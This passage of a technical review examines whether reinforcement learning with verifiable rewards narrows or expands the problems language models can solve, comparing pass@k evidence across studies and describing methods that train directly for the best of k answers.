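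Yue and colleagues measure the remaining room for improvement by subtracting a trained model's pass@1 from its base model's pass@256. On the held-out problems, this gap was above 40 points for all six algorithms. They treat it as a sign that current algorithms are far from the best possible. But some of the gap may be impossible to close, because a model that can't tell which of its answers is right can't raise its pass@1 all the way to its pass@256.

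They also tried three changes that might preserve coverage:

- **More answers per problem.** Raising the rollout group from 8 answers to 32 improved pass@k slightly at large k, but the pretrained model still overtook the trained one. This run lasted only 220 steps, so part of the improvement may come from shorter training.
- **A KL penalty.** With a weight of 0.001, the penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is the opposite of what Plyusov and colleagues found with a tuned penalty.
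- **A higher temperature.** Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers had the same entropy as the pretrained model's. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model improved slightly but stayed behind.

The temperature test may not fully remove the effect of the sampling settings. All the main tests used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely next tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If a model gives one next token a 90% chance and another 10%, a temperature of 0.6 raises the first to 97.5% in the usual implementation, and top-p then removes the second. If the split is 80% to 20%, both tokens survive. A moderately more confident model can therefore never take a route that a less confident one sometimes takes, however many answers it gives. Raising the temperature to 0.9 reduces this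 effect without removing it.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Training on another model's answers had a different result. Yue and colleagues compared the pretrained mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning and another trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The version trained on R1's reasoning solved considerably more problems than the pretrained model at every number of tries they tested, which they take as evidence that it had learned new ways of reasoning.

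The difference makes sense because RLVR can only reward methods the model itself samples, while a stronger teacher can show it methods it would never sample.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the distilled model learned from a much larger and more capable model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a small model can gain coverage from outside data, but reinforcement learning may still have helped create the methods the small model learned.

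A distilled model can also have wider coverage, solving more problems even if its answers to each one are similar. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's answers lost most of their variety when it learned from other models' reasoning.

### Could the base models be guessing?

In mathematics, automatic grading usually checks only the final answer, so a model can reason badly and still get credit. The risk is greatest on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. That is about 19 of thirty problems, as many as the trained Qwen model solved with 1,024 tries. Language models don't guess evenly across the range, but a high AIME score with this many tries is weak evidence of reasoning unless someone also checks the work.

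Yue and colleagues read and checked the reasoning behind some of the correct answers, those for problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its tries.

| Problems | Base model: problems with at least one valid solution | Trained model: problems with at least one valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
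| Problems with pictures | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME, the researchers removed 12 of the 30 problems because the pretrained model sometimes got them right without writing any reasoning. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. The researchers also left out one problem where the base model had skipped steps and they couldn't tell whether its reasoning was valid.

These checks show that base models can solve some hard problems properly on rare occasions. The AIME sample is too small to show which model does so more often.

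Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied the stricter standard to every answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a correct final answer and correct reasoning. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) A separate 8-billion-parameter language model judged each piece of reasoning several times.

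They compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, one of the trained models Yue and colleagues had also used. With ordinary pass@k, the pretrained model again caught up with DAPO and sometimes overtook it. With the stricter measure, DAPO stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the pretrained model's training data ended.

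The other benchmarks gave less support for an advantage for the trained model. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the pretrained model could also reach correct solutions with enough tries. On Minerva, DAPO showed no improvement even under the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because DAPO's training problems all had whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and answers in other forms.

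The result also depends on the judge's accuracy. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem by bad reasoning ten times, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions, there is a 40% chance that it accepts at least one. These errors favour the model that guesses more. A judge that rejects valid but untidy reasoning may penalise a pretrained model that has never learned to present its work clearly. Wen and colleagues read cases where a model had a few correct answers but no accepted reasoning and, like the judge, found serious errors.

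Lucky guesses therefore seem to explain much of the base model's lead on AIME. They can't explain the programming results of Yue and colleagues, because unit tests make a lucky pass very unlikely. But programming results also differ between models. Wen and colleagues found that another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, stayed ahead of its distilled base on most versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 tries.

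### How many tries is reasonable?

Another objection is that the base models win only because k is so large, since unlimited tries would give perfect coverage. On their project page, Yue and colleagues reply that it matters how likely a correct answer is. With about 30,000 possible tokens, the chance of typing a particular 200-token answer at random is roughly 1 in 10^895. The base models reached correct answers within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is a practical number to run.

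They also say that what reinforcement learning can teach a model depends on how often the base model already answers correctly. If its chance of a correct answer is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, millions of samples could include some correct answers to reward. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, they would probably include none.

A trained model can seem to solve problems its base model can't because the base was given too few tries. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported four AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved within 64 tries and its distilled base did not. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the base, which solved three of them within 1,024 tries and the fourth after 5,120. They published an example of the base model's correct reasoning for each problem.

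Both descriptions are accurate. Training adds four solved problems at 64 tries and none at 5,120. But 5,120 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 99% of the time, so that last success is meaningful only because of the published reasoning.

Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness. They say RLVR is useful because it makes correct answers much more frequent.

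### Counting only reliable solutions

Pass@k gives a model the same credit for a problem whether one of its thousand answers is correct or all of them are. Dragoi and colleagues (2025) propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a set share of its samples. Raising that share requires the model to be more reliable.

The two measures are closely related. Let C(t) be the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least t. Then

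pass@k = ∫ C(t) · k(1 − t)^(k−1) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

Pass@k is a weighted average over all possible thresholds. For k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. For k = 256, 92% of the weight is on thresholds below 1%, so pass@256 mostly measures how many problems a model solves at least occasionally.

Suppose a trained model can solve 60% of problems, each on 90% of its tries, while its base model can solve 70% of problems, each on only 2% of its tries. The base model has the higher pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, at about 70% to 60%. If we count only the problems a model solves on at least half of its tries, the trained model leads 60% to zero.

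A threshold doesn't make the base model's lead at large k disappear. It shows that the lead consists of problems the model solves rarely.

### Where the gain in single answers comes from

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examines what the rise in pass@1 consists of. It compares 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Unlike the plain pretrained models in most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, every base model in the main study already wrote long reasoning before answering. Many had learned to do so by distillation from DeepSeek R1.

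Long reasoning creates a complication, because every test limits the number of tokens in an answer. An answer that reaches the limit before giving a result scores zero, even if the reasoning so far is good. A model can therefore raise its pass@1 just by finishing sooner. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the change from answering before the token limit more or less often.
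- **Reliability** is the change from being right more or less often once an answer is finished.
- **Reach** is the trained model's score on problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong eight times, minus the base model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a pass@1 of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a pass@1 of 49.5%. Leaving reach aside, 16.5 points of the gain come from finishing more answers (an increase of 30 percentage points, with 55% of those answers right), and the other 3 points come from reliability.

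Each model wrote eight answers to each of 300 physics problems and to each MATH-500 problem. With answers limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, changes in whether models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in pass@1, counting both gains and losses. The base models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics answers at these limits.

Much of this gain disappears when the base model can use more tokens. Yang picked problems where a trained model had finished more often and scored higher than its base model at a 4,000-token limit. On these problems, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% when they could use 64,000 tokens. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, the base models rose from 38% to 59% with more tokens, below the trained models' 65%.

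Yang also tested each trained model at the token limit its developers had used in training. For 16 of the 20, the base model finished at least 93% of its physics answers at that limit, so finishing more answers could add little. Reliability rose in all 16, by 3.2 points on average, while finishing added 0.2 points. Reach added only 0.3 points on average across all 20 models, and at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets.

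The reliability score also has a weakness because the program that checked answers was strict about their form. In 12 of 40 sampled problems where the trained model was marked correct more often, the two models' solutions differed only in how they wrote the answer or how the program graded it.

### Did the trained models solve anything new?

Comparing reach could still miss a few real discoveries, so Yang checked 144 physics problems that a trained model had solved and its base model had failed in all eight tries. The base model got 56 more tries at 121 of them and solved 87. Of the remaining 34, 22 were no longer wins for the trained model alone when both models answered again, and 9 had answers that differed only in form, which left 3. Reading the other 23 problems without further sampling added 2, so only the trained model had solved 5 of the 144, or 3.5%, after these checks.

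Most of the apparent discoveries were therefore due to chance, since eight tries often miss a problem that a model can solve. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the base models solved 457 problems that the trained versions missed, and the trained versions solved 392 that the base models missed. Some of the trained models had learned to write answers longer than this limit, which would lower their count.

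Yang also looked for new steps by using language models to compare correct solutions from trained models with failed ones from their base models. The language models listed steps that appeared only in the correct solutions. A person confirmed 10 of these steps in a random sample, and 9 of the 10 appeared elsewhere in the base model's answers. This fits the view that training mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more consistently.

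The main comparison used only eight tries per problem (k = 8), so the study doesn't test whether base models overtake trained ones at large k. There is a small hint that they might. On problems that the other model had failed in all eight finished tries, the trained models solved 14% with eight tries and the base models 11%. With 24 more tries, the trained models solved 23% and the base models 27%. Yang treats these shares as similar.

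The definition of reach also leaves out some problems that could involve new knowledge, namely those where the base model was never right but left some answers unfinished. For example, if it got a problem wrong seven times and ran out of tokens once, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems made up between a tenth and a third of the gain. Counting them as reach would raise reach above two points for only one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points.

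In a separate experiment, Yang tried to add knowledge directly. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on hard physics problems and gave it help, such as hints about which physical principles apply or a stronger model's full solution. Each kind of help changed how the model behaved during training, but none of the four kinds that Yang could evaluate clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. The runs lasted at most sixty updates, so much longer training might give a different result.

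### How large is the narrowing?

The table shows how many problems only one of the two models solved. The percentages are shares of all the problems tested.

| Comparison | Tries per problem | Only the base model solved | Only the trained model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 1,024 | 13.3% | 0% |
| Yue and colleagues, MATH500 | 128 | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, after 20 passes through the training data | 256 | 15.6% | 3.9% |
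| Yang, physics, 18 pairs of models | 8 | 8.5% | 7.3% |

The base model scores higher in every row, by about 1 to 13 percentage points. The gap in the AIME row amounts to only four problems. The 12-point gap in Chen and colleagues' study of overtraining comes from a long training run on a fixed set of problems, and they argue that such a drop doesn't rule out that training added new abilities.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026), which proposes a training method intended to preserve coverage, found a smaller effect when it tested ordinary GRPO. The trained model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%. With up to 256 tries, the base model caught up with the trained one on some benchmarks and overtook it on others.

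The result can depend as much on the training settings as on which study is consulted. In Plyusov and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lowered pass@256 with groups of eight answers but raised it with groups of two. Narrowing is therefore common with the usual settings, but reinforcement learning with a verifier doesn't always cause it.

There is less evidence about larger models. Yue and colleagues wanted to compare DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its pretrained base, but they could generate only about 50 tokens per second, which made hundreds of long answers per problem impractical. They instead tested Magistral-Medium, which was close to the best reasoning models of mid-2025. Mistral had trained it from Mistral Medium 3 using only reinforcement learning. With one try, it solved about 7 more problems than its base on AIME 2024 and about 8 more on AIME 2025, out of 30 each. The lead shrank steadily as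 the number of tries grew, until there was little or no difference, but the base model didn't clearly overtake it.

Yue and colleagues have described their finding in stronger and weaker terms. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes lead author Yang Yue as writing that RLVR doesn't let a model solve problems its base model can't. On the project page, Yue and colleagues say they don't claim that reinforcement learning can never do this, and that larger models and more training data could change the outcome. In their NeurIPS talk, they said that trained models do not surpass their base models at large k, which is a weaker claim than saying that base models always do better.

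The evidence better fits the weaker version of the claim. In most of these tests, the trained model lost its lead when both models got more tries, and the base model often moved ahead by a few points. The trained model fell further behind mainly on small test sets or after long training on the same problems.

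## When does reinforcement learning reach answers the base model could not?

Most tests so far have used competition mathematics, where base models could already solve most problems given enough tries, leaving few new problems for reinforcement learning to solve. Researchers who argue that it can add new abilities have mostly trained models for longer or used other tasks, such as unfamiliar puzzles, formal proofs and searching documents for information.

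Here, "could not" means that the base model would almost never give the answer in any practical number of tries. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites a theoretical argument that ordinary reinforcement learning can't produce an answer that started with zero probability. That limit rules out very little, because few answers have a probability of exactly zero.

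### Training for longer

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* that long enough reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. According to the survey, they found lasting gains on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, and plateaus on others. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on writing program specifications, adds that the reported gains were largest where the starting model was weak.

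*Scaling Up RL* (2025), by the same NVIDIA researchers and others, describes a long run of this kind. The run started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1. It used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

Simply continuing the same run sometimes made the model worse, so the researchers took several steps to keep training stable. They sampled training answers at a high temperature, skipped problems that the model always or never solved, and added a small KL penalty. As the model moved away from the reference model, the penalty began to dominate the training objective, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model.

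The average score rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles, but the report doesn't include pass@k for larger k. Part of the puzzle gain also came from formatting. The starting model failed even simple arithmetic puzzles because it consistently used the wrong format to mark its answers. More tries don't fix a consistent mistake, so even at large k, better formatting could look like a new ability. On harder types of puzzle, the trained model often made little progress.

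In an independent test, Yang found that training did little to expand the set of problems a model could solve. Of the problems its base model failed in all eight tries, ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, solved only three in at least half of its tries. Across 16 models, the length of training barely predicted such gains.

Longer training can also raise accuracy without adding new solutions. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. A separate test used 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got right only after training. But the base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each.

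*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from post-training, describes a similar result on a 30-problem test. With 64 tries per problem, the base model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The developers then cancelled a planned longer run, so they never tested whether a method like ProRL would have done better.

*BroRL* (2025) studies sampling more answers to each problem as an alternative to taking more training steps. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including a correct one, while a group of 512 has a 40% chance.

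### From no puzzles solved to all of them

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more dramatic change. Its puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language, explained it in the prompt and wrote new puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions before.

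In one family of puzzles, called HAS, a program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence of colours. Sun and colleagues used 742 of these puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Their base model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained to follow instructions, scored 0% at pass@128. After training on the puzzles, it scored 100%.

Ordinary GRPO failed on these puzzles because no program passed every test, so every answer earned the same reward of zero. Two stages of training solved this problem:

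1. **Partial credit.** The reward was the share of tests a program passed, so the model could improve before it had solved a single puzzle. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test.
2. **Full solutions only.** The reward then went only to programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, and then it rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period of little visible progress.

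The partial-credit stage gave the model information about which failed programs were closer to working, but no worked solutions. In the next stage, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles at every step, or about 346,000 programs over 450 steps. Even if only one program in a thousand had worked, the model would have produced about three working programs every four steps.

The base model might still be able to solve these puzzles, despite scoring 0% at pass@128. If one in 10,000 of its programs worked, 128 tries at each of 100 puzzles would still have a 28% chance of producing no successes. But ordinary GRPO made no progress from the same starting point, which suggests that any successes were too rare to learn from. This is strong evidence that training can find solutions that were previously out of practical reach.

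Partial credit isn't always enough. On a harder family called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never solved a puzzle. In another experiment, the model learned to solve HAS without partial credit by first practising on an easier family, puzzles about matching colour patterns. Its success on HAS was then nearly complete. Practising on puzzles that treated colours as binary numbers didn't have this effect, although the two easier families were about equally difficult.

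Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills transfer, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the model on single skills, such as handling a rotating box or a moving one. It then solved 60–70% of tasks that combined two skills, up from almost none. It still failed nearly all tasks that needed a different kind of solution. These figures are average success rates, so they don't show what the base model could have solved with hundreds of tries.

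### Combining skills the model already has

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly what a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard to say what counts as new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems that needed between 2 and 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted a solution only if both the final answer and the reasoning were correct, so a lucky guess was very unlikely to count.

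| Operations needed | Base model with 128 tries | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solved nearly all | No gain, whatever the training problems |
| 11–14 | Solved some | Gain after training on problems with 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | Solved almost none | Gain after training on problems with 11–14 operations |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the "edge of competence", meaning difficult but not out of reach. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%.

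Of the three rows, the one for 15 to 20 operations is the most convincing evidence, because the base model almost never solved these problems and they were longer than the training problems. With 11 to 14 operations, the base model could already solve some problems, so training may only have made rare solutions more common. With 2 to 10 operations, pass@128 had almost no room to rise.

The base model also needed some of the relevant skills. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of pretraining data made up of the simplest problems set in a different context, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that share was at least 1%, reinforcement learning could raise pass@128 on harder problems in that context by up to 60%. When it was 0.1% or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill, even though half of the problems used in reinforcement learning came from that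 context.

Further training on text prediction before reinforcement learning can also help. Zhang and colleagues added a "mid-training" stage that used text from problems similar to those the model would later practise on. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give an example of a model combining skills. They pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then used GRPO to teach it to reduce a string to a single letter. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", for example, the pretrained model can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". During reinforcement learning, it learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step.

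These shortcuts mattered because answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the hard problems one rule at a time. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 tries at each. After further training, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 tries.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first fine-tuned it to remove one logic gate at a time. The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits that were too long for this method, even with 1,024 tries. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 tries at each. All of these solutions used a shortcut. The model also applied a shortcut that training had never required, getting it right on 7 of 9 circuits.

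In the letter experiment, fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers brought faster improvement at first but then stalled. This method trains the model to repeat everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps. GRPO also uses failed answers, so it can discourage steps that appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

With a higher token limit, the starting models might have solved the hard problems using a longer procedure, much as many of the base models in Yang's study did better when they could write more. The experiments therefore show that reinforcement learning can build a shorter procedure out of familiar steps, but not that it was needed to solve the problems.

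### Proofs and program specifications

Two recent papers report large gains on tasks where a program can check each answer. In *AuXSpec*, a 27-billion-parameter model wrote formal descriptions of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3% of 300 problems within 256 tries, up from 85.7% before. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved. It also did better with 8 tries than the starting model did with 256.

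*Reap* (2026) describes a system that searches for formal mathematical proofs. On 244 problems from the MiniF2F benchmark, reinforcement learning raised pass@32 from 62.3% to 78.3%, with 40 problems gained and one lost. More training raised pass@32 to 79.9% with no further losses. Differences this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance.

In both papers, reinforcement learning started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found in experiments on MATH that fine-tuning can reduce the number of problems a model solves with many tries. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning could therefore come from recovering abilities that fine-tuning had made harder to reach. Comparing the final model with the model before fine-tuning would help to separate recovered abilities from new ones.

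The proof results also depend on how efficiently the system searches. On problems that every version solved, the median search covered 901 positions before reinforcement learning and 3 afterwards. The starting system might therefore have found some of the trained system's 40 new proofs if it had searched longer.

### Agents that search for information

An agent can act several times before it answers, for example by searching a set of documents, reading the results and searching again. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapt pass@k to this setting as PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use up to T rounds of search. Some questions need more than one round. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent usually has to identify the director first.

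Zhai and colleagues used an instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as their base model. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 search questions and fine-tuned another on worked solutions to the same questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five rounds of search. Each row of the table covers 100 questions, and the gains and losses are relative to the base model.

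| Test questions | Base model solved | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 73 (3 gained, 7 lost) |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 85 (5 gained, 2 lost) |
| Mathematics without search | 84 | 84 (3 gained, 3 lost) | 89 (5 gained, none lost) |

On the two-step questions, the base model scored slightly higher with one attempt, 36.3% against 33.5%. The model trained with reinforcement learning moved ahead at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in mathematics.

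The numbers are small, however. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. Another reason for caution is that the fine-tuned model gained five mathematics problems and lost none, although its training included no mathematics. Another version, trained with an extra reward for finding new documents, gained four two-step questions and lost three.

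The difference between the two training methods is clearer. On the two-step questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the fine-tuned model missed, and the reverse happened once. Fine-tuning also made the searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

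Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts, but failure in 64 attempts can't show that the base model would never succeed. They explain their result as training shifting probability towards strategies the base model already used, which suggests that the base model could already solve the newly solved questions, but only rarely.

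*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports larger gains from training the open model GLM 4.5 Air. In one experiment, the model wrote reports drawing on many biomedical papers, and an automatic grader checked how many of the required facts each report contained. The average score rose from 66.0 to 85.0 after three rounds of training. The best score among k reports also rose at every k tested, and the trained model's best of two beat the base model's best of sixteen.

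The paper concludes that the trained model solves problems in two attempts that the base model can't solve in sixteen. But an average score doesn't show which questions improved. The average could rise because the trained model includes a few more facts in every report, even if no complete failure becomes a success. The test also had only 65 questions.

Another experiment did track individual questions, using a version of the agent trained on difficult research questions. Of the questions the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% in some of its 16 attempts. No question went from always solved to never solved. Training had left out the questions that the base model always or never solved, so the model hadn't practised on them.

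Sixteen failed attempts are weak evidence that the base model cannot solve a question. If it had a 3% chance of solving each of these questions on any one attempt, 16 new attempts would solve about 39% of them without any training. Giving the base model another 16 attempts at the same questions would show how much of the change came from training.

### Is there a rule?

The table compares the studies that count how many problems only one of the two models solved.

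| Study | Tries per problem | Problems tested | Only the trained model solved | Only the starting model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AuXSpec*, program specifications | 256 | 300 | 33 | 1 |
| *Reap*, formal proofs | 32 | 244 | 40 | 1 |
| Zhai and colleagues, two-step search | 64 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| *What Broke & Why* | 64 | 30 | 0 | 1 |

The specification and proof results are hard to dismiss as chance, and they are very different from the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* suggests that such conflicts often come from differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

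Together, the studies suggest that reinforcement learning tends to expand what a model can solve when the model rarely succeeds but already has the skills it needs, and training can reward some kind of progress. That reward can come from occasional successes, partial credit or practice on related problems. Training is more likely to narrow what the model can solve when the model can already solve most of the problems and training keeps repeating them. This pattern fits the earlier finding that pass@256 rose when training used only problems with no observed success.

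The rule is too imprecise to predict the outcome of a training run. The two families of practice puzzles in the Manufactoria study were about equally hard, but only one prepared the model for HAS. Partial credit worked on HAS but not on PREPEND. Before training, a developer can measure how often a model succeeds, but may find out only afterwards whether it had the right skills to build on.

None of these comparisons uses the strongest current models. When such a model proves a new mathematical theorem, the proof shows what pretraining, post-training and search can achieve together, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed. To find that out, the developer would have to give the base model the same problem and the same number of tries.

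## How can a model be trained directly for its best answer out of k?

Ordinary reinforcement learning may or may not preserve a model's rare solutions. A developer who cares about them can instead make pass@k the training goal. The gradient of a goal is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest. As shown earlier, the gradient of pass@k on one problem is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by

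k(1 − p)^(k−1)

where p is the chance that one answer is correct. For k = 8, this weight is about 7.5 on a problem with p = 0.01 and about 0.06 on one with p = 0.5. Compared with training for pass@1, the balance between the two problems shifts towards the harder one by a factor of about 120.

### Estimating the weight from a few answers

The true value of p is unknown during training. The trainer sees only one rollout group, perhaps eight answers, and how many of them are correct. Substituting the observed share of correct answers for p in the formula fails on the problems that matter most.

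For a problem with p = 0.01, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, and nearly all of these contain exactly one. The model can learn only from these groups, but their observed share of correct answers is usually 1/8, which makes the problem look much easier than it is. The formula then gives a weight of 3.1 instead of the 7.5 it would give for the true p.

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) show how to avoid this in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the chance that k − 1 other answers all fail, so the trainer can estimate it for each answer using only the other answers in the group. If only one answer of eight is correct, that answer gets the full weight of 8. Occasionally another answer is also correct, and then the weight is zero. Over many groups, the weight averages exactly 7.5.

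Training a model directly for its best answer out of k requires sampling enough answers to estimate pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* that no unbiased estimate is possible from fewer than k answers.

### Credit for what an answer adds

The most direct way to train for the best of k would be to sample k answers and reward all of them whenever at least one is correct. The resulting training signal is right on average but very noisy, because wrong answers get the same reward as a correct one in their group. Tang and colleagues note that the noise grows in proportion to k.

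Their solution is to credit each answer only with what it adds:

credit for answer i = best reward in the group − best reward among the other answers

When answers are either right or wrong, an answer gets a credit of 1 if it is the only correct one in its group, and 0 otherwise. If two of eight answers are correct, all eight get 0, because removing any one of them would still leave a correct answer.

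The rule needs no separate estimate of p, since a correct answer gets credit only when the others fail. But it leaves most groups without any signal. The chance that a group of eight contains exactly one correct answer peaks at 39%, when p is 1/8, and is 7% when p is 0.01 and 3% when p is 0.5.

Tang and colleagues also tried subtracting the group's average credit from each answer's credit. If one answer in eight is correct, it then gets 7/8 and the others get −1/8 each, so the model also learns from the wrong answers. They call this variant biased because it no longer trains for exactly the intended goal, but the bias is small. On average, the variant trains for pass@7 instead of pass@8.

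The same idea works for graded rewards, where only the best answer gets credit, equal to the difference between its reward and the second-best answer's. It also works for majority voting, where an answer gets credit only if removing it would change the result of the vote.

### Training for fewer answers than the group contains

In Tang and colleagues' method, k is always the number of answers sampled in a group. Walder and Karkhanis's method lets a trainer sample n answers and train for any k up to n.

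Suppose again that two of eight answers are correct, and let k = 4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight answers. Each correct answer appears in 35 of these selections and is the only correct answer in 20 of them. Its credit is the average of what it adds across all 70 selections, which is 20/70, or 0.29. A wrong answer never adds anything, so its credit is 0. The two correct answers no longer cancel each other's credit completely, because many selections contain only one of them.

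A simpler version skips the comparison with the other answers. Each answer then gets the share of the 70 selections that both include it and succeed, which is 0.50 for a correct answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. This version is also unbiased but noisier. Walder and Karkhanis used the version with the comparison in their main experiments.

For graded rewards, the trainer sorts the answers by score. Eight answers give 70 possible selections of k = 4. The top answer is the best in 35 of them, the second in 20, the third in 10, the fourth in 4 and the fifth in 1. The bottom three are never the best. These counts follow a simple formula, so the trainer doesn't have to list the selections, and the calculation takes little longer than sorting the scores. In the coding experiments, the score was the share of tests that a program passed.

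### Groups with and without an answer

In the version Walder and Karkhanis preferred, credit is never negative. Adding the same amount to every answer's credit doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates noisier, since the model gets pushed towards whatever it happened to sample. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces this noise by subtracting an average reward. That is harder here, because each answer's credit depends on the other answers.

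Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, found a suitable amount to subtract. They call their method MaxPO, and its credit has a simple interpretation:

credit for answer i = average best reward of k answers including i − average best reward of k answers excluding i

In the group of eight with k = 4, every selection that includes a given correct answer succeeds. Selections that leave it out succeed only if they include the other correct answer, which 57% of them do, so its credit is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. For a wrong answer, 71% of the selections that include it succeed, compared with 86% of those that leave it out, so its credit is −0.14. The credits in a group always add up to zero.

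Takashiro and colleagues tested this change by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for k = 2 with either their method or Walder and Karkhanis's, using the same software and data. With their method, average pass@256 across five mathematics benchmarks was 5.2% higher for the Qwen model and 2.4% higher for the Llama model. An indirect measure of noise in the Llama model's gradients was also 77% lower by the end of training. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few tries.

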